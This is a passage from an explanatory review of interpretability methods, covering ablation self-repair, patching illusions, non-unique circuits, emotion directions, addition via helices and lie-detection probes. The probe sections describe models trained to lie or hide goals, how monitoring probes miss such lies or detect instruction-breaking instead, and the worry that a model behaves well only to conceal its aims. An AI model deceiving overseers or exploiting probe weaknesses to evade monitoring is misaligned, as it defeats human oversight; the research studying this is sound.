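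Part of the effect came from the way a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges what remains. By a rough estimate, this accounted for up to 30% of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that behaved like the opponent in the example above. They doubted that self-repair had any single explanation, and warned that some of it might be a side effect of putting the network into states that no real input would produce. Otchy and colleagues had raised a similar worry about suddenly silencing part of a brain. In a network, however, compensation cannot come from regrowth or relearning, because it appears within a single run while the parameters stay fixed.

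### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like self-repair comes from relationships already present in the intact network. They had four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judge the truth of paired statements that were alike except that one was true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, were responsible for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

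Instead of deleting the core, they turned its signal down gradually. Let *a* be a core neuron's activation on one statement and *a*′ its activation on the partner statement. With *m* as the midpoint of the two and *Δ* = *a*′ − *a*, they set the activation to

*m* − *λΔ*/2,

where *λ* is the *dose*. At *λ* = 1 nothing changes. At *λ* = 0 the core no longer distinguishes the true statement from the false one, and at *λ* = −1 it has the activation that belongs to the other statement.

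At each dose they measured how much other components, mostly neurons, contributed to the correct verdict. A spare that switches on when the core fails should contribute a constant amount until the signal gets low enough, and then suddenly more. A component that responds to the core all the time should change steadily. Ahmad and colleagues proposed that its contribution *E* follows a straight line,

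*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*,

where "own" is its contribution when the core is neutral and *γ* is the slope.

When Google's Gemma model judged true statements, one neuron had an "own" value of −0.33 and a *γ* of −0.73. According to the line, this neuron lowers the margin in favour of the correct verdict by 1.06 in the intact model, but by only 0.33 when the core is neutral. At *λ* = −1 it raises the margin by 0.40. Someone who knew only the results before and after an ablation might conclude that the neuron had started compensating for the damage, even though the same line describes its effect throughout.

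Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes *counterweights* and the 16 with positive slopes *relays*. That ratio may not be typical, because they had picked components whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". They fitted each line at three doses and tested it at two doses in between, with a typical error of about 9% of the component's range. A curve predicted these results even better than a line, so the experiment supports a gradual response more than an exactly straight one. A gradual response is still evidence against a sudden switch.

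Ahmad and colleagues also returned to the indirect object circuit, using two of the name movers as the core. Ten other heads in the circuit came late enough for the core to affect them, and seven fitted the proposed rule, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a negative name mover, and the next steepest, −0.13, to a backup head. They conclude that Wang and colleagues saw the release of an opposition that already existed.

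This is convincing for the negative name mover, but less so for the backup heads. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A true backup that always contributed a little, and contributed more as the name movers failed, would also have a negative slope. One of the seven backup heads that could be tested is the third name mover, which favours the right answer in the intact model. Two of the seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero. The results make it unlikely that most of these heads are inactive until an ablation, but they don't show that the network has no redundancy.

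The idea of a dose also reveals a problem with ablation itself. Replacing the core's activation with a fixed value *v* is equivalent to choosing the dose

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/*Δ*.

If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, then *m* = 3 and *Δ* = −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −3. This pushes the signal well beyond its value for the false statement rather than just removing it. Substituting an average is safer, but the dose still varies. For one of the two name movers, the dose averaged close to neutral but fell outside the range from 1 to −1 for 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for the other. A finding that a head is necessary may therefore depend on what the experimenter put in its place.

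### The patching illusion

Researchers often suspect that a network represents something in a *direction*, a particular combination of many activations, rather than in one neuron. They can patch a direction without changing the rest of the component's activity, and can search automatically for the direction whose patch best produces the desired answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce that answer through a pathway the network does not normally use.

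Suppose a component has only two activations, *u* and *w*. *u* is 1 on the first prompt and −1 on the second, but nothing later in the network uses it. Changing *w* would change the answer, but *w* is 0 on both prompts. If we patch *u* + *w* from the first prompt into the second and leave *u* − *w* unchanged, the sum becomes 1 while the difference stays at −1. This makes *u* = 0 and *w* = 1, so the patch changes the answer through *w*.

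| Patched into the second prompt | *u* | *w* | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | None |
| The whole component | 1 | 0 | None |
| Only *u* + *w* | 0 | 1 | Towards the first prompt's answer |
| Only *u* − *w* | 0 | −1 | Away from it |

The patch on *u* + *w* succeeds because *u* differs between the prompts and *w* can affect the answer. But *u* cannot affect the answer and *w* does not differ between the prompts, so the component plays no part in the difference between the model's ordinary answers to the two prompts. Makelov and colleagues call *u* disconnected and *w* dormant.

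Makelov and colleagues found a real example in the indirect object task. Patching one direction in an MLP layer changed the model's answer as if the layer stored the position of a name, although Wang and colleagues had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. The same thing may happen when researchers edit a model's factual knowledge. Others had noticed that altering a layer's weights can change a fact even if the layer doesn't seem to store it, and Makelov and colleagues suggest that the edit opens a dormant route. They don't reject patching altogether. They also found a direction in the residual stream for the same position information, and further experiments confirmed that the model used it.

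A patch that sets *w* to a value it never has on these prompts shows what the network could do, but not how it ordinarily gets its answer. Kupfermann and Weiss guarded against a similar problem in animals by requiring experimenters to fire a command neuron in its normal pattern.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. A network might also use two directions that normally cancel each other out, in which case neither is dormant. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely to be as common as the illusion seems.

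Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a check that doesn't require settling this dispute, which is to compare the patch with one that replaces the component's whole state. They prove that if a state is split into perpendicular parts, then, to a first approximation,

effect of one part + effect of the rest = effect of the whole.

In the table above, the two partial patches have opposite effects that add up to the zero effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In one of their examples, patching a learned direction just before the output of a small model that judged film reviews moved its answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. The rest of the state must have moved the answer back by about twice the effect of replacing the entire input.

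They trace most of this excess to the search method, which rewards larger effects without limit. In tests across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they set the search to match the effect of the whole state instead. Comparing a part with the whole takes little computation and should catch many exaggerated results. Passing the check does not prove that the network uses the direction, because one could train a direction to have an effect of the right size.

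### What a patch can establish

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers often conclude more from these experiments than they should. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of models that refuse harmful requests. If changing the activations in some layer changes how often a model refuses, researchers can conclude only that the intervention affects refusal on the kinds of prompts they tested, not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the intervention would work on new prompts designed to get round it. Similarly, ablating a circuit shows an effect of that ablation, but does not rule out that another circuit would explain the behaviour equally well.

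Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind the usual inference from patching to a mechanism:

- The circuit includes every route by which the network produces the behaviour.
- The patch does not activate a dormant route.
- The measurement captures the behaviour of interest.

The backup heads are a problem for the first assumption, and the patching illusion for the second. Lin and Liu examined ten papers on the inner workings of networks and found that none had a section stating its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. A larger check of 30 papers gave a similar result, but it is weak evidence about what the papers contained because it used only titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu's summary, "Validation is not identification", is right about faithfulness scores but slightly unfair to Wang and colleagues, who tested whether their circuit was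 complete and reported that it failed the test.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that circuits are often not unique. The study used a simple copying task, in which a model is given a sequence such as "A B C D", later is given "A B C" again, and should predict "D". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data. An automatic method removed connections one at a time if their loss made little difference, and the remaining connections formed the circuit. Across five models, five sets of tokens and three repetitions, this produced 75 circuits.

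The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models copy the two kinds of token by different mechanisms. Connections found with one set of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token sets achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on the same kind of tokens also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many circuits that do the same job. When two connections can substitute for each other, a small difference in the data may determine which one the search removes first.

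To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Using the same tests, they then found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The copying result is therefore probably not due to insensitive tests, though the models might still treat rare and common tokens differently at a finer level than connections between components.

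In Mackie's terms, each circuit is like one of several complete ways for a fire to start. A connection can be necessary within the circuit that a search finds without being necessary in the whole network. The connections that circuits share are better candidates for being necessary in the whole network, like the virus in the yellow fever example, but even a connection that appears in most circuits may have a substitute.

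When a search can return many circuits, researchers usually choose the most faithful one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits, found by four standard search methods, on four tasks, including the indirect object task. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on one set of prompts, then measured how often it gave the same answers as the intact model on new prompts. Depending on the search method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs.

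The score also depended heavily on the type of ablation. In a task about comparing years, Geng and colleagues made circuits of equal size by altering a published one. The worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced signals from outside the circuit with activity from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they set those signals to zero. They think this happens because the components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network. Replacing those signals changes what the components do, so a circuit may score well because it still works with the replacements, not because it contains what the model uses. In support of this, they took 100 cases in which the worse circuit persistently scored higher and restored selected signals from the intact model. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 of them.

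However, the test on new prompts also replaced the signals outside the circuit. The test shows that a faithfulness score can disagree with another reasonable measure, but it does not show which of the two circuits is closer to what the intact network does.

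## Defining a network's capacity by a component

Researchers often name a component of a network after a human capacity or mental state, such as language, deception or fear. A name like "fear direction" is harmless if it only identifies the component, as "Broca's area" identifies part of the brain. It becomes misleading when people treat the component's activity as the capacity itself, and conclude that a model is afraid whenever its fear direction is active, or honest whenever its deception direction is inactive. The opposite mistake is to deny that a network has a capacity because it works differently from a human brain. Both mistakes resemble defining vision by V1, because people judge whether the capacity is present by its mechanism, without an independent way to tell.

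### Emotion directions

To find a direction for fear, researchers compare a model's activations on text that conveys fear with its activations on other text. They can then *steer* the model by adding the direction to its activations. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) calls a direction *v* of this kind a "functional-emotion vector" if the model's behaviour changes when an experimenter adds

*s*‖*h*‖*v*

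to its activations *h*. Here *v* has length 1, ‖*h*‖ is the overall size of the activations, and *s* sets the strength of the steering.

A direction could meet this definition without doing what fear does. A model needs some way to represent fear to write a thriller, and strengthening that representation might make its stories more frightening. The direction would then count as functional even if it represented only the *topic* of fear. The definition also doesn't specify how the behaviour must change, and a strong enough push in almost any direction will change it somehow.

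A better test would start from what emotions do. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) applies such a test to Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions", a claim about the model's behaviour and not about whether it feels anything. In animals, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. The paper argues that Claude's emotion representations affect its output without producing this reorganisation. The test doesn't define emotion by animal tissue, since a network could in principle pass it. However, decision speed is a doubtful requirement because a typical language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, whatever its state.

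*Social Priors* (2026) uses more cautious names. It describes six directions found from texts that people had labelled by emotion. The directions had an average AUROC of about 0.8. AUROC measures how well a direction separates two groups, as the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Stronger steering along the directions also produced larger changes in the transfers that models made in tests of cooperation. But neither result explained the effect under study, which was why fine-tuning had changed the models' behaviour. The paper therefore calls the directions "emotion-associated" and does not attribute feelings to the models.

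In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish three claims that a feature's name can confuse. A feature may predict whether a text is positive or negative, it may let an experimenter make the model's output more positive, or the model may use it to judge the text. Each claim needs its own test. They also warn against inferring that information is absent because a feature is inactive. For example, a feature for animals might stay inactive when a text mentions a lion because a narrower feature for lions already carries the information.

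### Lie-detection probes

That warning matters for lie detection. A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers train it on honest and dishonest answers, and it flags an answer as a lie if its score passes a threshold. To conclude that a model is not lying because the probe has not flagged its answer, researchers need evidence that the probe usually flags lies. They can get that evidence only by identifying some lies without the probe. If they counted only flagged answers as lies, the probe would never miss one by definition, so its perfect record would not show that it can detect lies.

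In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving define lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. A model fine-tuned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the words without any belief about them. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to lie or keep secrets. They found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, which makes earlier tests of lie detectors on them hard to interpret.

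Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own. Some, for instance, acted on the belief that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers looked for the belief in the reasoning that the models wrote before answering, and also set new tasks in which the belief mattered although nobody asked about it. One was to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the form of the verb depends on the speaker's gender. The models with gender secrets showed the expected belief in 60% of such cases when trained from one base model and 78% when trained from another. The probe needs this kind of independent measure, but the measure is still partly circular. As the researchers acknowledge, establishing what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection, so they could test detectors only on lies that were detectable in some other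 way.

The detectors did much worse on these models than on models that had simply been told to lie. Cooney and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the fraction of lies caught and the fraction of honest answers correctly passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The median fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for an existing type of probe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for their own probe, which uses the activations when a model answers the question "Did you lie?" Another language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the experimenters had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

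At a balanced accuracy of 0.52, the absence of a warning is almost no evidence that an answer is honest. If a probe with this accuracy wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, it catches only 5% of lies, since (0.05 + 0.99)/2 = 0.52. If half of a model's answers were lies, about 49% of the answers that the probe did not flag would still be lies. The threshold was part of the problem. The existing probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a lower threshold could have caught more lies, but with more false alarms.

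*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a clearer case of a probe missing information that the network contains. The Liars' Bench benchmark includes lies about whether a model knows the answers to hazardous questions. Of three probes tested on these lies, only the one trained on the benchmark detected them. The activations therefore distinguished the lies from honest answers, but the other two probes did not detect the difference. A language model that judged the transcripts also failed, because a transcript does not show whether the tested model knows the answer it denies knowing. Researchers can check this by testing the model's knowledge separately.

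Probes sometimes generalise well. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained only on "contextual" falsehoods also detected "introspective" ones, such as a model's denial of its own hidden goal. Across eight models with hidden goals, one type of probe had a median AUROC of about 0.91. A score based on the model's own report did equally well, so in this test the probe had little advantage over asking the model.

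### What the probes detect

Even a probe that separates lies from honest answers may be responding to something else that accompanies lying. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by having models play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first asked each question five times without the role and kept only those the model consistently answered correctly. This measured the model's ordinary belief without relying on a probe.

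Most of the earlier probes separated the characters' false answers from the model's ordinary true ones. But only the false answers followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both kinds of answer after the same instruction. They also tested whether the probes detected obedience rather than honesty. In one example, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it.

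The table gives the AUROC of four probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" probe of Cooney and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Probe trained on role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
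| Probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe of von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the obedience test, and the exception ranked answers backwards on some of the other tests. These probes apparently classify an answer that breaks an instruction as a lie. The new probe's training data included examples in which the model was told to answer incorrectly, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. Its success with the characters is better evidence, because it was not trained on them. It may still depend on something else that accompanies truth and that nobody has tested. On Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 with the characters.

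The definition of lying also affects the result. An actor who plays a flat-earther is not lying, so a probe that gives the character's answers a low score might be right about lying in the ordinary sense. Von Klinski and colleagues accept that role-play is not a clear case of deception, but they count it as lying because users see the same false claims whatever the model's reason for making them. That is sensible for detecting misinformation, but it does not measure an intention to deceive.

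### Judging networks by human standards

Probes can lead people to see a human trait where there is only a correlate of it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish two forms of the opposite error in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*.

The form they call *auxiliary oversight* is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, researchers could ask it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they could compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Models often do better on the probability comparison, because the question also requires them to make explicit judgements about grammar. Models may likewise fail a problem when they have to answer at once, but solve it if they can write out intermediate steps. The mice that ran to the central target after losing V1 had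 a similar problem.

The other form, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is to deny that a model is competent, even when it performs as well as people, because it uses a different method. Millière and Rathkopf point out that if a human competence includes its physical implementation by definition, a silicon computer can never have it, and that this impossibility would be "logical, rather than empirical". This is the missing-area argument applied to silicon instead of a fish's brain. They recommend comparing the procedures that people and models follow, regardless of what physically carries them out. This works well for addition but is less obviously right for pain, where the materials might matter.

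Millière and Rathkopf would credit a model with addition only if it used a general and flexible method, though not necessarily the human one. A model that relied on a huge table of memorised sums, like Block's conversation machine, would not qualify because it could not answer sums missing from the table.

Correct answers alone do not show that a model has such a method. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine telling a model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asking for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. They propose that a model can do something if, under some suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By "trying" they mean only that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the output, and they offer a behavioural test for this:

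- the output should change when a relevant part of the question changes, such as 23 becoming 24;
- the output should stay the same when an irrelevant part changes, such as "What is 23 + 34?" becoming "What is the sum of 23 and 34?"

A model that always outputs 57 fails the first part of the test, so the experimenter discards its answer and judges its ability to add only on the questions where it tries to add.

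If answers can be discarded, an experimenter who wants to find a capability could dismiss every wrong answer as a case of not trying, much as a defender of the traditional view of working memory could call every failed task too hard. Harding and Sharadin guard against this by requiring the experimenter to fix the test in advance, and they advise caution about any capability that a model tries to use on only a few questions. They accept that behaviour cannot always show whether a model has a capability, and that researchers may have to look inside the model.

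### Adding with angles

People usually learn to add large numbers column by column, carrying a digit when necessary. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked inside three language models and found a very different method. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%.

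The models' activations for a number *a* approximately fit a formula for a generalised *helix*, or spiral:

helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), ...],

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. *C* is a matrix of constants that the researchers fitted to the activations. Each cosine and sine together give the position of a hand on a dial with *T* marks.

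This method could add 23 and 34 as follows. On the dial with 10 marks, each unit turns the hand by 36°. The hand for 23 goes round twice and stops at 108°, the mark for 3, and the hand for 34 stops at 144°. The angles add up to 252°, the mark for 7, which is the last digit of the answer. On the dial with 100 marks, each unit turns the hand by 3.6°, so the angles are 82.8° and 122.4°. They add up to 205.2°, the mark for 57. The number 157 would have the same position as 57 on every dial, but the first term in the formula, *a* itself, differs between the two numbers.

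In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into an answer. To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched activations from one sum into another, but replaced the real activations for a number with values from the helix formula. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the first sum's answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activations hurt performance about as much as removing the activations entirely.

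This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add, though the details are less certain. Others have proposed that models do arithmetic using many rules of thumb encoded in individual neurons. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix captured less of what mattered for the task than a general statistical summary of the same activations.

This uncertainty doesn't cast doubt on Llama's ability to add two-digit numbers, for which 98% accuracy is strong evidence. Denying that the model adds because it doesn't carry digits would define addition by a human method, and would also imply that a child who counts on her fingers isn't adding. GPT-J's ability is more debatable, but only because it gets nearly a fifth of the sums wrong.

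### "Language units"

Looking for human-like parts in a network can still be useful, if nobody assumes they must be there. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language areas. Neuroscientists scan people reading sentences and strings of non-words, and pick out the regions that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words to 18 language models. In each model, they selected as "language units" the 1% of units that most clearly responded more to the sentences.

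They then ablated the language units in ten of the models. Before the ablation, the models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Afterwards, the five models for which they give examples produced gibberish. When they instead ablated the same number of random units, four of the five still finished the sentence correctly, and the other wrote about a lazy lamb. Scores on standard language tests fell noticeably after they ablated only an eighth of 1% of the units.

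The result supports the claim that these models depend on the selected units more than on typical ones when they process language, but it does not show that the units are specifically for language. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas often keep their arithmetic and reasoning, which is good evidence that those areas are specialised. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that this separation is not evident in language models. Every task is given to a model in words, so a model that cannot process its input will fail them all. The units might therefore be needed for the model to work at all, rather than for language in particular.

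*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that the ablation set the units to zero, which can push them to abnormal values. Some units in language models have unusually large activations. If the test selected these, zeroing them would disturb the model much more than zeroing random units, making the comparison unfair.

Later studies have found narrower effects. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that ablating the units most responsive to a grammatical construction reduced performance on it by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. But how consistently the same units responded to a construction did not predict how much ablating them affected performance. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) searched 17 models for units specialised for Chinese or English. Ablating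 the "Chinese" units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating the "English" units did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. This asymmetry reversed when the researchers chose the units by another method. Units, like brain areas, may therefore be misnamed if they are named for their activity alone.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialised for demanding reasoning and for *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe. They found evidence of reasoning units in only three of ten models and of theory-of-mind units in four, including a version of Mistral-7B but not Phi-3.5-Mini. Phi-3.5-Mini may still be able to work out what a character in a story believes, because the ability might be spread over many units or the test might have missed the relevant ones. We can find out by asking it about stories in which a character has a false belief,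 which is how AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the ability.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Someone might reply that even when a network gives the right answers, its method matters because no test covers every situation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to study how networks work in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Developers do not know how their systems will behave in unfamiliar situations, and standard behavioural safety measures may fail if a model behaves well only to conceal its aims.

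Harding and Sharadin describe a simpler case in which the method mattered. The language model BERT scored highly on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Researchers suspected that it relied on crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. By that rule, "The dog chased the cat" would imply "The cat chased the dog". When they wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance fell. Their suspicion about BERT's method had led them to failures that the original tests had missed.

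The reply is correct, but it is a reason to find out how a network works, not to require that it work like a person. Resemblance to people is useful evidence when we know how the human method extends to new cases, as we do with column addition, which works for numbers of any length. Once researchers understand an unfamiliar method, they can use it to make predictions too.

A table of all 10,000 sums in Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition test would score 100%, better than any of their models, but it would have no answer for 100 + 1. A model that adds with angles might do better on larger numbers, but GPT-J may not. Its activations change abruptly at 100, which suggests that it represents three-digit numbers differently. Its success with smaller numbers is therefore weak evidence that it can add larger ones, and it needs to be tested on those before anyone relies on it to add them.
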